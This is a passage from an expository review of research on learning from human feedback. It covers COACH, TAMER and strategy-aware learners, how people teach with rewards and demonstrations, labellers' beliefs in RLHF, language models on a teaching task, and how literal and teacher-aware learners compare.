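The group that saw an improvement differed significantly from both others. Tiredness cannot explain this, because all three groups judged the same step at the same point in training.

The results fit the advantage function less well in other ways. If a dog always takes the detour, another detour has an advantage of zero, yet the participants who watched this dog gave the most negative feedback on average. The dog that got worse should have received more negative feedback than the dog that stayed the same, but there was no significant difference between these two groups. People may also have compared the dog's route with the best one, whatever the dog had done before. The study is good early evidence that feedback depends on the learner's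 behaviour, but not that people subtract exactly V(s).

### A robot that learned in minutes

MacGlashan and colleagues also used COACH to train a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera. Every 33 milliseconds, the robot chose to move forward, move backward, turn left, turn right or do nothing. The teacher, one of the paper's co-authors, gave feedback of +1, +4 or −1 with a game controller.

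People typically react 0.2 to 0.8 seconds after the event they mean to judge. So the robot applied each button press to the action it had taken 0.2 seconds earlier and, with decreasing weight, to the actions before that. This fading record of past actions is an *eligibility trace*. For +1 and −1, the weight halved about every 0.45 seconds further back in time. For +4, it halved only about every four minutes, so one press could reinforce almost everything the robot had done in a lesson.

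The robot learned five behaviours, each in less than two minutes, including time to check that it worked. Three were simple responses to a pink ball, such as following it. For the fourth, the teacher trained the robot to approach the ball and then turn away, and separately trained it to do the same with a cylinder. When both were present, the robot went back and forth between them.

The teacher taught the fifth behaviour by *lure training*, a method from animal training. The robot already followed the ball, so the teacher used the ball to lead it to the cylinder and then pressed +4. Afterwards the robot drove to the cylinder without the ball.

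In this early demonstration, relative feedback worked on a fast, noisy physical system. The teacher knew the algorithm and chose feedback to suit it, so the result doesn't show how well most people would do as teachers.

### TAMER and fixed judgements

The same teacher also trained the robot with TAMER, a method Knox and Stone introduced in 2008. TAMER learns to predict how much feedback each action will receive, then picks the action with the highest prediction. It assumes feedback depends only on the action and the situation, which makes it a literal learner.

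This assumption can send the learner back to a worse action when praise fades. Suppose a TAMER learner in the three-action example gets +4.5 for the second action and +9.5 for the third. It switches to the third action, and the teacher's praise then shrinks towards zero. Once the prediction for the third action falls below 4.5, TAMER goes back to the second action, and the teacher has to correct it. A COACH learner would stay with the third action, because weak praise still makes an action more likely and zero feedback changes nothing.

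MacGlashan and colleagues produced this effect on the robot. They used many rapid rewards to teach it to stay still when it saw the ball, and then taught it to move forward when it saw only the cylinder. When they showed it both objects, it correctly stayed still, but after they rewarded it once for this, it drove forward. That single reward was so much smaller than the earlier total that it lowered TAMER's prediction for staying still below its prediction for moving.

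With TAMER, the robot learned the three simple behaviours but not the two that the teacher built up from parts. It failed to alternate between the ball and the cylinder because of forgetting. But lure training failed because TAMER cannot apply one reward to a long series of past actions, so that failure is not evidence against fixed judgements.

TAMER can in principle handle changing feedback, because the action with the highest advantage is always the best one, whatever the learner currently does. It would choose correctly if its predictions for all actions were up to date, but it gets new feedback only for the actions it takes.

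### When COACH goes wrong

In *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) consider two kinds of feedback in which the teacher does not compare actions with the learner's current behaviour. The teacher may report only the immediate reward of each step, or may give 1 for the right action and 0 for any other. They argue that COACH can settle on a poor policy in both cases because it ignores the discount factor γ.

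In their example, the learner can go left for a reward of 4 followed by a reward of 10, or right for an immediate reward of 10. Going left is worth 4 + 10γ, so it is better only if γ is above 0.6. With feedback on immediate rewards, COACH compares 14 with 10 and chooses left whatever γ is.

Shah and colleagues repair this with *episodic COACH*, which counts the steps t since the start of each attempt and uses the update

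Δw = α · γᵗ · f · e

Here e is the sum of ∇π/π over all the actions so far in the attempt. If γ is 0.5, the second reward on the left counts as 5 instead of 10. Going left is then worth 9, and the learner correctly goes right.

They prove that this version converges under immediate rewards, right-or-wrong feedback and advantage feedback, though possibly only to a local optimum. With advantage feedback, the sum e also credits earlier actions with later praise and blame. This does no harm on average, because the advantages of later actions average zero under the learner's own policy. The paper's abstract says that the original COACH can fail with advantage feedback too, but its analysis accepts MacGlashan and colleagues' argument that the original converges in that case.

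The proof for right-or-wrong feedback relies on the fact that a learner earns the maximum, 1 + γ + γ² + …, only if every action is right. This requires the number of decisions to be independent of the learner's actions. Suppose an attempt ends when the learner reaches a goal one step away. Going straight there earns 1. If γ is 0.9, a learner that takes one wrong step away and then two right steps back earns 0 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 1.71. MacGlashan and colleagues describe a similar problem, the *positive reward cycle*, in earlier systems that treated praise as a reward to maximise.

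Shah and colleagues also compared the methods with simulated feedback on a 10 × 10 grid. Episodic COACH learned well from all three kinds of feedback, while TAMER did badly with immediate rewards and had difficulty with advantages. But Q-learning, a standard method that treats any feedback as an immediate reward, also did well with all three, so a learner may not need to interpret the feedback correctly to succeed at such a simple task.

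### What silence means

In COACH, silence counts as zero feedback and leaves the policy unchanged. But a dog trainer who gives treats and never punishes may use silence to mean "wrong". *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback* (Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues, 2014) introduced learners that account for such habits.

Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015), in *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, describe the model in full. The teacher decides whether an action was correct, and gets this wrong with probability ε. The teacher stays silent with probability μ₊ after an action that seems correct, and with probability μ₋ after one that seems wrong. This gives

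p(silence | correct) = (1 − ε)μ₊ + εμ₋

p(silence | wrong) = εμ₊ + (1 − ε)μ₋

Suppose a learner picks one of four actions at random, so the action has a 25% chance of being correct. The teacher, who misjudges 5% of actions, says nothing about this one. The table shows how the chance that the action was correct depends on the teacher's habits.

| Teacher's habit | μ₊ | μ₋ | Chance that the action was correct, after silence |
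|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly rewards | 0.1 | 0.9 | 5% |
| Mostly punishes | 0.9 | 0.1 | 67% |
| Does both equally often | 0.1 | 0.1 | 25% |

In the studies by Loftin and colleagues, people taught a virtual dog to chase away rats that came from different sides of the screen. Volunteers, many of them from dog-training groups, mostly rewarded in 125 of 227 training sessions (55%), used both reward and punishment in 93 (41%), mostly punished in 6, and gave little feedback in 3. In the first three studies on Mechanical Turk, about 86% of sessions used both reward and punishment, and 11% mostly used reward. How often a teacher's silence is informative therefore depends a good deal on who is teaching.

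One study compared its own algorithm, SABL, with two algorithms that treated praise as +1 and punishment as −1. SABL learned the whole task in 53% of sessions, while the other two did so in 17% and 19%. SABL ignored silence in this study because it assumed that people rewarded and punished equally often, so the comparison did not test learning from silence. The gain came from treating each response as evidence about which action was correct instead of as an amount of reward.

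A second study did test silence, using a version of SABL called I-SABL that estimated each teacher's habits from situations in which explicit feedback had already shown the right action. I-SABL learned the whole task in half of its sessions, and in significantly fewer steps than SABL. These early results came from a favourable group, since teachers began about three quarters of the sessions by mostly giving rewards.

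SABL and COACH can treat the same silence in opposite ways. If a teacher stops praising an action because the learner has mastered it, a learner that takes silence to mean "wrong" may abandon the action. This was probably rare in these short sessions. Only 4 of the 144 sessions in the first study had a teacher who usually rewarded correct actions in the first half and usually said nothing about them in the second. This count misses smaller reductions in praise, and longer training gives teachers more reason to stop responding.

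### What labellers believe the system can do

COACH tolerates a teacher who is wrong about how the learner usually acts now, because that error shifts the baseline by the same amount for every action. A mistake about what the learner will do next is more serious. An action's value depends on what follows it, so this mistake can make the worse of two actions look better.

*A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual method of training chatbots on people's comparisons. In its main example, a car can take a short road along a cliff or a longer, safer road inland. Suppose the cliff road is worth 1 if the car arrives and −1 if it goes over the edge, and the inland road is worth 0. A labeller who expects the car to go over 10% of the time values the cliff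 road at 0.8 and prefers it. One who expects this 60% of the time values it at −0.2 and prefers the inland road.

Both labellers want the same thing, but a learner that attributes every label to the reward function would conclude that they want different things. Dandekar and colleagues instead model the probability that a labeller prefers clip 1 to clip 2 as

p(clip 1 preferred) = σ(β · [A₁ − A₂])

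A₁ and A₂ are the total discounted advantages of the actions in each clip, calculated for the policy the labeller imagines the system will follow. An earlier model has the same formula, but in it labellers imagine a perfect system.

According to Dandekar and colleagues, labellers should ideally choose according to the best policy that training on the available comparisons can produce. That policy may be far better than the system's current one but still imperfect. If the comparisons are unlimited and noise-free, and the system can carry out a perfect policy, labellers should assume a perfect policy.

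Their main theorem limits the harm from a wrong belief. If the labeller misjudges the value of one action in one situation by δ, the trained system loses at most

δ / (1 − γ)

in total reward. With an error of 0.5 and γ = 0.9, that is a loss of at most 5. The theorem assumes noiseless comparisons of single steps and a system that stores a separate choice for each situation. A tighter version multiplies the limit by the share of time the system spends in that situation, with later visits discounted. If that share is 2%, the largest possible loss is 0.1.

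For several errors, the paper replaces δ with the largest one. This does not hold if two of the errors concern the same situation. If a labeller undervalues the best action by δ and overvalues another by δ, the action they choose can be up to 2δ worse than the best one each time.

They then tested the effect of labellers' wrong beliefs in a simulated grid with a goal and two cliffs. The system took a fixed share of its steps at random, and the simulated labellers could be right or wrong about that share. The table shows the average total reward after training.

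| Random moves the labeller assumes | System moves at random 0% of the time | 10% | 30% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.9 | 3.1 | −4.1 | −8.5 |
| 10% | 3.5 | 1.5 | −4.9 | −10.9 |
| 30% | 1.7 | −0.9 | −3.7 | −8.2 |
| 50% | 3.5 | −0.3 | −4.1 | −7.4 |

Correct beliefs gave the best result for three of the four systems. The exception was the system that moved at random 10% of the time, which did better when labellers assumed it was perfect. In these results, expecting too little did more harm than expecting too much, although Dandekar and colleagues warn mainly about the latter. Assuming some randomness in a system that had none lowered the result by at least 4.4 points, while assuming perfection in a system that moved at random half the time lowered it by 1.1.

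### An experiment with driving videos

To test whether beliefs affect real labels, Dandekar and colleagues asked people to compare 15 pairs of videos of a simulated self-driving car. In each pair, both cars drove legally, but one drove faster and the other more cautiously. Beforehand, one group watched a video of the car driving well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third watched no video. The researchers recruited 259 people and, after attention checks and balancing the groups, analysed 46 in each.

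People who had seen the crash preferred cautious driving more than people who had seen good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small. If one picks a person at random from each group, the one who saw the crash is 31 percentage points more likely to be the more cautious of the two than the less cautious. Neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no introductory video. The analysis included only answers that participants gave with extremely high confidence.

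The crash may have made people more cautious about driving in general, not only about this car. To check whether it had changed their view of the car, the researchers asked participants which skills the car still needed to learn. GPT-4 rated the answers for safety concerns, and the ratings were lower in the group that had seen the crash. This supports the researchers' explanation, but a general fear of accidents could also have influenced the answers.

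Dandekar and colleagues recommend showing labellers examples of the system's current behaviour before asking them to compare its actions, and updating those examples as training proceeds. They warn that a company could use this method to manipulate labels by hiding the system's failures, so the examples should be a representative sample of its behaviour. They did not train a system on the labels from the driving study, so whether showing such examples would improve a system trained on human labels remains untested.

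## How people and language models choose what to teach

A teacher-aware learner has an advantage only if its teacher plans, so its designer needs to know how often real teachers plan. Psychologists have compared how people act with and without someone learning from them, and have tested whether people adapt their teaching to a particular learner. Many people choose actions and answers for their effect on a learner, but fewer seem to correctly predict the learner's reaction.

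### Showing and doing

A cook who is teaching a beginner to prepare chicken may wash their hands slowly and in full view, although a quick wash would do just as well for dinner. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016), in *Showing versus Doing*, studied this difference with routes through a grid. They imagine an observer who sees a route j and uses Bayes' rule to infer the reward function R, on the assumption that the person is only trying to score. A teacher who wants to inform this observer chooses routes by

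P_show(j | R) ∝ P_observe(R | j)^α

The exponent α does the same job as the rationality parameter β.

Suppose a person who wants to reach goal A takes each of two routes half the time, while a person who wants goal B takes the first route 20% of the time and the second 5%. An observer who first thinks both goals equally likely then gives A a probability of 71% after seeing the first route and 91% after seeing the second. A teacher with α = 1 takes the second route 56% of the time, and a teacher with α = 10 takes it 92% of the time.

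In the first experiment, 60 people recruited through Mechanical Turk moved around a grid with three possible goals, and Ho and colleagues analysed data from 59 of them. One group earned a bonus for each correct goal they reached, while the other earned a bonus based on how well a partner did after watching them. For two of the goals, the researchers counted how many times in three rounds each person entered the goal from the more informative side. People who were teaching did so 1.82 times on average, compared with 1.05 times for people who were only scoring (p < 0.001).

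People took a special route even though it was hardly necessary, since their partner would see which goal they reached. But the teachers' average of 1.82 out of 3 means they took the less informative side in about 40% of these rounds. For the third goal, the teachers swerved more on the way although the model predicted no difference between the groups, perhaps to make it obvious that they were heading straight for the goal.

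In the second experiment, people had more to communicate. Another 60 people crossed a grid with orange, purple and cyan tiles, and Ho and colleagues analysed 58 of them. Each colour was either safe or took away two points, and white tiles were always safe. Everybody knew which colours were safe and earned points for their own route. The teaching group also earned the points that a watcher would win on a different grid with the same colours.

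People who only wanted to score took short routes. Teachers walked over more kinds of safe tile, stayed on safe coloured tiles when they could have used white ones, and went back and forth across the border between two safe colours. They returned to visited squares 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 times for those who only wanted to score, but still won about as many points. A model of a person who plans routes to score fitted the scorers better, and the teaching model fitted the teachers better, even when the scoring model was allowed as many random moves as it needed to fit the data.

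Ho and colleagues then gave both sets of routes to a standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithm, which assumed that every route came from someone who only wanted to score. The algorithm recovered the true rewards more accurately from the teachers' routes. This early result agrees with the simulations in which a planning teacher helped a literal learner. Milli and Dragan later used the same human data to train simulated robots.

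Later experiments found similar choices in other tasks. *Teaching Recombinable Motifs Through Simple Examples* (Ham, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) asked 151 people to make necklaces that would teach a learner a set of recurring patterns. Their necklaces were simpler than randomly chosen ones containing the same patterns, and a model of a teacher who avoids examples with several interpretations reproduced this preference. *Teachers recruit mentalizing regions to represent learners' beliefs* (Vélez, Chen and colleagues) scanned the brains of 28 people while they chose examples for a learner who had to answer multiple-choice questions. A model that chooses evidence according to its effect on the learner described their choices best.

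These experiments are good evidence that people consider what an observer will infer. They do not test whether people will say something untrue to help, because the teachers in every task chose among true examples or safe routes.

### Praise as a message or an incentive

If a learner only wants rewards, they work as incentives, and the teacher must make sure that the desired behaviour earns the most. If the learner is instead trying to find out what the teacher wants, a reward can just mean "that was right". Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019), in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, tested which kind of learner people have in mind when they teach.

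People trained a virtual dog on a grid of nine tiles. The dog had to follow a path from the bottom left corner to a house in the top right corner and avoid a garden that covered four tiles. Feedback ranged from an electric shock (−1) to treats (+1), with scolding, nothing and praise in between.

The test relies on the positive reward cycle, in which a learner earns more by repeating a loop than by finishing the task. Suppose the owner gives a reward of 0.5 for each step forward along the path, 1 for entering the house, and nothing for a step back. The dog is one step from the house and discounts rewards by a factor of 0.9 per step. Going in earns 1 and ends the session. Stepping back and forward forever is worth 0.45 / (1 − 0.81), or about 2.37, so a dog that maximises reward never goes in. The owner could prevent this by giving a penalty of more than 0.26 for each step back, or by giving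 less for the steps along the way. A dog that takes praise as a message avoids this problem because it infers that each step forward is correct.

The table shows how Ho and colleagues looked for these cycles. The "loop" is a six-step walk that follows the path, turns off through the garden and returns to the start.

| Experiment | People analysed | What they trained | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 39 | 24 different dogs that made one move each | 36 people's feedback contained a positive reward cycle |
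| 1b | 80 | The same, with only physical or only verbal feedback | 36 of 40 people with physical feedback and 35 of 40 with verbal feedback produced a cycle |
| 2a | 37 | One dog that improved over a week, whatever the feedback | On the last day the loop earned +0.67 on average |
| 2b | 41 | One dog that improved and then made no mistakes for seven days | The loop then earned +0.19, not significantly different from zero |
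| 3a, 3b, 3c | 540 | Programs that learned from the feedback, shown as a dog or a child | People could teach the whole task only to programs that took feedback as a message |

In experiment 1a, the researchers also asked people which sequences of feedback a dog would like. For example, 32 of the 39 thought a dog would prefer two scoldings and three praises to no feedback. Most people therefore created cycles that they themselves thought a reward-seeking dog would enjoy.

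The third set of experiments is the most useful for machine learning, because the programs could exploit people's mistakes. Each experiment had 180 participants and six programs, four that maximised reward and two that inferred the behaviour the teacher wanted. All six learned to stay on the path, but the reward maximisers then tended to walk up and down it collecting praise instead of entering the house. Programs that could plan ahead did worse than those that learned by trial and error, because planning made them better at finding these cycles.

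In simulations, all six of these programs were able to learn the task from a teacher who gave a large reward for entering the house and punished steps backwards or into the garden. People did not switch to such feedback when they saw the dog walking up and down. On average, they rewarded the steps along the way as much for the reward maximisers as for the other programs, and in one experiment they gave more to the programs that planned ahead.

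People also seem to look for a message in the punishment they receive. According to *Punishment: Incentive or Communication?*, people expect a punishment that communicates disapproval but leaves the offender no worse off to work as well as one that makes them worse off.

This is strong evidence against treating human praise as a quantity to maximise, but weaker evidence that people plan. A teacher who says "right" after each correct step and "wrong" after each mistake is sending a message but is still being truthful. A planning teacher would have noticed that the message was not working. Ho and colleagues also found that only 15 of the 39 people in experiment 1a clearly followed the right-or-wrong pattern. Another 16 rewarded the dog for stepping onto any path tile, even in the wrong direction, and the other eight used various patterns.

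In the second set of experiments, people gave less praise as the dog improved, as the advantage function underlying COACH predicts. But after seven days without a mistake, when a correct step was no better than the dog's usual behaviour, they still gave average feedback of 0.43 for the steps along the way. People seem to base praise on both the dog's progress and whether its action was right.

### Untrue answers to an optimiser

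In the dog-training task, people kept giving feedback that did not work. In the curve-searching task of Colella and colleagues (2020), where the screen displayed the program's current estimate of the curve, most people steered the program successfully. The program queried the curve's height at the point where the estimated height plus the uncertainty was greatest, so people could redirect it by reporting a false height.

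After some practice, each of the 21 participants answered ten questions on each of ten curves and then five questions on each of 20 curves. The score, from 0 to 100, was the highest true value among the points the program had asked about so far. For comparison, the researchers ran the program 25 times on each of the same curves with true answers. Scores were significantly higher (p < 0.001) and rose significantly faster (p = 0.031) with the participants' answers than with true ones.

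Participants read on-screen instructions to give the height of the curve at the marked point, so a false height did not answer the question. They all received a cinema ticket whatever their score. They still gave false heights, apparently because they understood that the goal was to find the top of the curve.

These departures varied widely in size, with an average of 19.7 points, a standard deviation of 26 and a long tail of large values. These figures fit better with many answers near the truth and a smaller number of large distortions than with Colella and colleagues' description of most answers as far from the true height. A model of such a teacher would have to allow for both near-true answers and large distortions in the same session, as the learner in the ten-person word game did.

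Knowing how the program worked helped only a little. Nine participants reported good knowledge of the statistical method behind it, and 12 reported poor knowledge. Overall scores did not differ significantly between the groups, though scores rose somewhat faster among those with good knowledge (p = 0.042). With so few people, this comparison could easily miss a real difference. Still, the result suggests that people can learn to steer a program by watching it.

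### Teachers who infer and teachers who follow a rule

Averages can hide differences between teachers. In *Mentalizing and heuristics as distinct cognitive strategies in human teaching*, Harootonian, Griffiths and colleagues (2025) designed a task that distinguishes people who reason about the learner from people who follow a simple rule. *Mentalizing* means using theory of mind to work out what somebody knows or wants.

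The teacher sees a graph of circles joined by lines, or edges. Each circle is worth some points. The learner knows only some of the edges. It takes the best path it knows from the top to the bottom and collects the points on the way. The teacher sees all the edges and the path the learner took, and reveals one edge so that the learner can find a better path next time.

The ideal teacher first works out which sets of known edges, K, would have led the learner to take that path. It then chooses the edge x with the highest expected gain:

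U(x) = Σ p(K | path) · [V(K + x) − V(K)]

V is the number of points on the best path available to a learner with that knowledge.

In a small example graph, the learner can go through a left circle worth 1 point or a right circle worth 5. One edge leads down from the left circle to a circle worth nothing, and two edges lead down from the right circle, each to a circle worth 3. The learner goes left and earns 1 point.

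A learner that knew the edge to the right circle and at least one edge below it would have gone right and earned 8 points. If the teacher initially gave the learner a 50% chance of knowing each edge, five equally likely combinations of knowledge remain for the three edges on the right. In four of them, the learner does not know the edge to the right circle. Revealing that edge gains 7 points in three of the five cases, or 4.2 on average. Revealing one of the lower edges gains 7 points in only one case, or 1.4 on average.

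A simpler rule, the *reward heuristic*, adds the points at the two ends of each edge and reveals the edge with the highest total. Here it gives 5 to the edge that leads to the right circle and 8 to each edge below it, so it reveals a lower edge that the learner probably cannot reach. The *teaching score* is the expected gain of the chosen edge divided by the gain of the best one. In this example, the heuristic scores one third.

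In the first human experiment, each person taught on 20 graphs and their mirror images. People's average scores fell into two clusters. The higher-scoring people's choices fitted the ideal teacher, who infers what the learner lacks, while the lower-scoring people's choices fitted simple rules such as the reward heuristic. No single model of a human teacher would therefore fit both clusters well, and a learner that expected an inferring teacher would be wrong about the lower-scoring people.

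The same people can also use different strategies. In two further preregistered experiments, people reasoned about the learner more in some environments than in others. When the reward heuristic worked well on the practice graphs, people came to rely on it and did worse on test graphs where it failed.

Prompting people to think about the learner reduced this problem. Before teaching on each practice graph, one group marked three edges that the learner probably did not know. They taught better than people without this step, and the improvement lasted into the test, which did not include the step. Another group marked three edges next to high-value circles instead. This made them follow the reward heuristic more and could lower their scores on the test graphs.

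Harootonian and colleagues attribute the pattern to the effort of inferring what a learner knows, when a simple rule is often good enough. *The Cognitive Foundations of Teaching* (2026) argues more generally that researchers have often treated theory of mind as a requirement for teaching and overlooked simple rules, which also underlie teaching in some other animals. The graph task suggests that some people do infer the learner's knowledge and others can when prompted, but that useful teaching does not prove the teacher has made this inference.

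### Language models on the same task

*Do Large Language Models Mentalize When They Teach?* (Harootonian, Ho and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 language models on the graph task, including OpenAI's GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The models received the edges, points and learner's path as text. Each language model usually completed the task 30 to 40 times, with 40 graphs per run and no feedback. The researchers then fitted the same models of teaching they had used for people, including the ideal teacher, the reward heuristic and methods that look for good paths without considering what the learner knows.

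Most language models scored close to the ideal teacher, in the range of the better human teachers. The ideal teacher's strategy also best described most models' choices. Results were more mixed for four models (o3-mini, Llama 4 Maverick, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5), whose runs fit different strategies, as different people do. GPT-4o came closest to people in both the average and the spread of its scores.

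The models also tended to score lower on the graphs where people scored lower. Across the 20 graphs, the correlation between model and human scores was about 0.76 to 0.89 for seven models. It was not significant for GPT-3.5 and Llama 4 Maverick.

Comparing the spread of scores across a model's runs with the spread across people needs some caution, because Harootonian and colleagues set eight of the 12 models to give their most probable answer each time. Repeated runs of one of these models therefore differed mainly in the order of the graphs. Thirty such runs are much less independent than 30 people, so a narrow range of scores is partly a result of the method.

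A second experiment gave language models the prompts that had changed people's teaching. The models marked edges before teaching on 15 practice graphs, then taught on five test graphs without this step. They chose sensible edges both when they had to mark ones the learner probably did not know and when they had to mark ones next to high-value circles.

But marking the unknown edges did not reliably improve the models' teaching, and several models did worse after one of the prompts, especially the one about high-value circles. Some did worse even on the practice graphs, where they chose an edge to teach immediately after marking three edges. One possible reason is that most models already taught well and had little room to improve. Harootonian and colleagues also suggest that a model may treat the marking as a separate instruction and not use the marked edges when choosing what to teach.

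Harootonian and colleagues point out that a model could fit the ideal teacher well without representing what the learner knows, if it had learned a complex shortcut that maps paths and points to good choices. The instructions made it easier to infer the learner's knowledge, because they told the models that the learner takes the best path it knows and explained examples of good and bad advice. A harder test would use learners that choose paths in unusual ways, or graphs on which likely shortcuts fail.

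### Language models as labellers

Developers can also use language models instead of human raters to label data for another system. The graph study makes it plausible that such a model could plan its labels, since most of the models tested chose helpful information for a learner with gaps in its knowledge. But labeling data differs from the study's task in several ways, so the study doesn't show whether models actually plan their labels.

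In the graph task, the model has information about its role as a teacher, what the learner has just done and how the learner chooses. A model that compares two chatbot replies usually has only the prompt, the replies and some instructions for judging them. Without information about the learner, it has little basis for choosing a label that corrects a particular mistake. The learner is also harder to predict in this case, because training may combine thousands of labels before the learner's behaviour changes.

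The graph task also does not allow untrue answers, since the teacher can reveal only edges that exist. A model that reveals the most useful edge might still not answer yes to "theatre" when the target is "cello". Researchers could test this by having language models answer questions in the word game, with and without a description of what the learner currently believes, and counting how often the answers change. Until somebody runs such a test, a learner that treats a language model's labels as steps in a plan relies on an assumption that the graph study does not support.

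## What happens when the learner's model of the teacher is wrong

A designer usually cannot check in advance whether the people or language models that label the data will plan their answers. The learner's likelihood still has to assume that they do or that they don't, and either assumption can be wrong. A learner that takes labels literally misses some of the information in a planning teacher's labels, and one that assumes planning draws unsupported conclusions when the teacher is simply labeling truthfully.

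### Four pairings of teacher and learner

We can calculate the harm from each mistake in the two-option example, where one label has to show which option has the higher reward. With β = 100, the teacher-aware learner is 98% confident that the label identifies the better option, and the literal learner is 60% confident. Each learner's confidence is correct if the teacher is the kind it expects.

One way to grade the learner is the *log score*, the natural logarithm of the probability that it gives to the correct hypothesis. A perfect score is 0, and the score falls without limit as that probability approaches zero, so confident mistakes cost the most. For a truthful teacher and a teacher-aware learner, the average score is

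0.6 × ln 0.982 + 0.4 × ln 0.018 = −1.62

The last column of the table gives the fixed probability for the correct hypothesis that would earn the same score.

| Teacher | Learner | Average log score | Equivalent probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | Teacher-aware | −0.09 | 91% |
| Planning | Literal | −0.52 | 60% |
| Truthful | Literal | −0.67 | 51% |
| Truthful | Teacher-aware | −1.62 | 20% |
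| Either | Ignores the label | −0.69 | 50% |

A teacher-aware learner with a truthful teacher does much worse than a learner that ignores the teacher. The truthful teacher's label points to the wrong hypothesis 40% of the time, and when it does, the learner gives the correct hypothesis a probability of only 1.8%. A literal learner also misunderstands a planning teacher, but it still scores better than it would with a truthful one, because the planning teacher's label points to the correct hypothesis more often.

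### How likely planning must be

Suppose the teacher plans with probability p and is otherwise truthful. If the teacher plans, awareness raises the score by 0.43, from −0.52 to −0.09. If the teacher is truthful, awareness lowers it by 0.95, from −0.67 to −1.62. Awareness therefore pays on average if

0.43 · p > 0.95 · (1 − p)

which means that p must be above about 0.69. If p is below about 0.61, the teacher-aware learner would do better to ignore the label.

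The break-even point depends on how much the learner infers from a label. If the planning teacher and the teacher-aware learner both have β = 20, awareness helps when p is above 0.51. If both have β = 200, p must be above 0.83. A designer who is unsure about the teacher can therefore reduce the risk by assuming a lower β, but the learner will then learn less from a teacher who does plan reliably.

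### An order that holds in every shared task

Milli and Dragan prove that the four pairings come in the same order in every *common-payoff game*, a game in which all players receive the same payoff. The payoff can be the accuracy of the learner's conclusion or the reward that it later earns. Let H₀ be the truthful teacher, R₀ the literal learner, H₁ the planning teacher and R₁ the teacher-aware learner, and let U be the payoff of a pair. Then

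U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁)

The proof has one line for each inequality:

- R₁ is the best response to H₁, so R₀ cannot do better with H₁.
- H₁ improves on H₀ for a learner that takes things literally, or at least does no worse.
- R₀ is the best response to H₀, so R₁ cannot do better with H₀.

The theorem holds even if the planning teacher is clumsy or biased, provided that the literal learner does at least as well with the teacher's plan as with truthful behaviour. The same proof works at any depth of reasoning, so a learner that overestimates its teacher's depth by one level does no better than a learner that reasons one level less, paired with a teacher that reasons one level more.

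The literal learner therefore has the better worst case. Its lowest payoff is U(H₀, R₀), while the teacher-aware learner's is U(H₀, R₁), which is never higher. A designer who knows nothing about the teacher and wants to avoid the worst outcome should choose the literal learner.

But the theorem only ranks the payoffs and does not limit the gaps between them, so it does not show that misreading a truthful teacher always does more harm than misreading a planning one. Suppose the learner in the two-option example can act on its conclusion or do nothing. Acting on the right conclusion earns 1, acting on the wrong one loses 2, and doing nothing earns 0. The literal learner is only 60% sure, so it does nothing and earns 0 with either teacher. The teacher-aware learner is 98% sure, so it acts, earning 0.95 on average with a planning teacher and losing 0.20 on average with a truthful one.

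The order is the one that Milli and Dragan predict, yet the literal learner's mistake is now the expensive one. Awareness pays here if the teacher plans with a probability of just 0.17. If a wrong action costs 20, the teacher-aware learner still acts. It then earns 0.62 with a planning teacher and loses 7.40 with a truthful one, so the break-even point rises to 0.92. In general, if awareness gains G with a planning teacher and loses L with a truthful one, it pays when

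p > L / (G + L)

Some of the inequalities can also be equalities. If the learner in the two-option example only has to name the better option, both learners name the one the label indicates, so awareness makes no difference. In the paperclip game of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot makes the same number of paperclips and staples whichever kind of human it expects, so neither misreading makes the outcome worse.

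The proof also assumes that each learner makes the best use of its beliefs, which Thompson sampling doesn't do when only the next choice counts. After one truthful label in the two-option example, a literal learner using Thompson sampling picks the better option 52% of the time, and a teacher-aware one 60%. The teacher-aware learner is overconfident, but this makes it follow the label almost every time, and no learner can do better than following a label that is right 60% of the time.

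### A test on human demonstrations

Milli and Dragan tested this order in 2019 on the human routes from *Showing versus Doing*, where people crossed a grid of coloured tiles either just to score or also to teach a watcher which colours were safe. Each of the three colours could be safe or unsafe, so there were eight possible reward functions. A simulated robot started by treating all eight as equally likely, updated after every step of a route, and guessed the most probable one at the end. Milli and Dragan measured its performance by the share of correct guesses.

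The teacher-aware robot assumed that a teaching person maximises

r′ = r + κ · [b_after(θ) − b_before(θ)]

Here r is the number of points for a step, b(θ) is a literal robot's belief in the true reward function before and after that step, and κ is how much the person cares about teaching. Milli and Dragan took the model's settings from later work by Ho and colleagues, who had chosen them to match these same routes. The test therefore favoured the teacher-aware robot.

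As the theorem predicts, the teacher-aware robot did significantly worse with people who only wanted to score than the literal robot did with people who were teaching. With people who were trying to teach, the literal robot did slightly better than the teacher-aware robot, but the difference was not significant, so the result is best read as a tie. With simulated people who followed the teaching model exactly, the teacher-aware robot did better, so its inference worked and the problem was that real teachers differed from the model.

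Milli and Dragan suspected that some people in the teaching group had simply walked to the goal, so they compared how well the literal and teaching models fitted each person. The literal model fitted 89.7% of the people who only wanted to score better than the teaching model did, but the teaching model was the better fit for only 70.0% of those in the teaching group. They then simulated a group in which 70.0% of people followed the teaching model and the rest followed the literal one. The teacher-aware robot's accuracy fell by about ten percentage points, to 90%, while the literal robot's accuracy hardly changed.

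Another model assumes that the same person mixes the two kinds of behaviour, following the teaching model with probability α at each step and the literal model otherwise. The best fit to the whole teaching group was α = 0.5. Even a mixture with α = 0.01 or α = 0.99 predicted the routes far better than either pure model, probably because each pure model assigns almost no probability to some steps that people took.

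When every simulated teacher had α = 0.5, the teacher-aware robot was right 97% of the time. When each simulated teacher instead had an α estimated for one of the real people, the robot's accuracy fell to 90%. The individual values formed roughly two clusters, so an average did not show how far some people were from the robot's model. Harootonian and colleagues later found a similar division between people who infer what a learner lacks and people who follow a simple rule.

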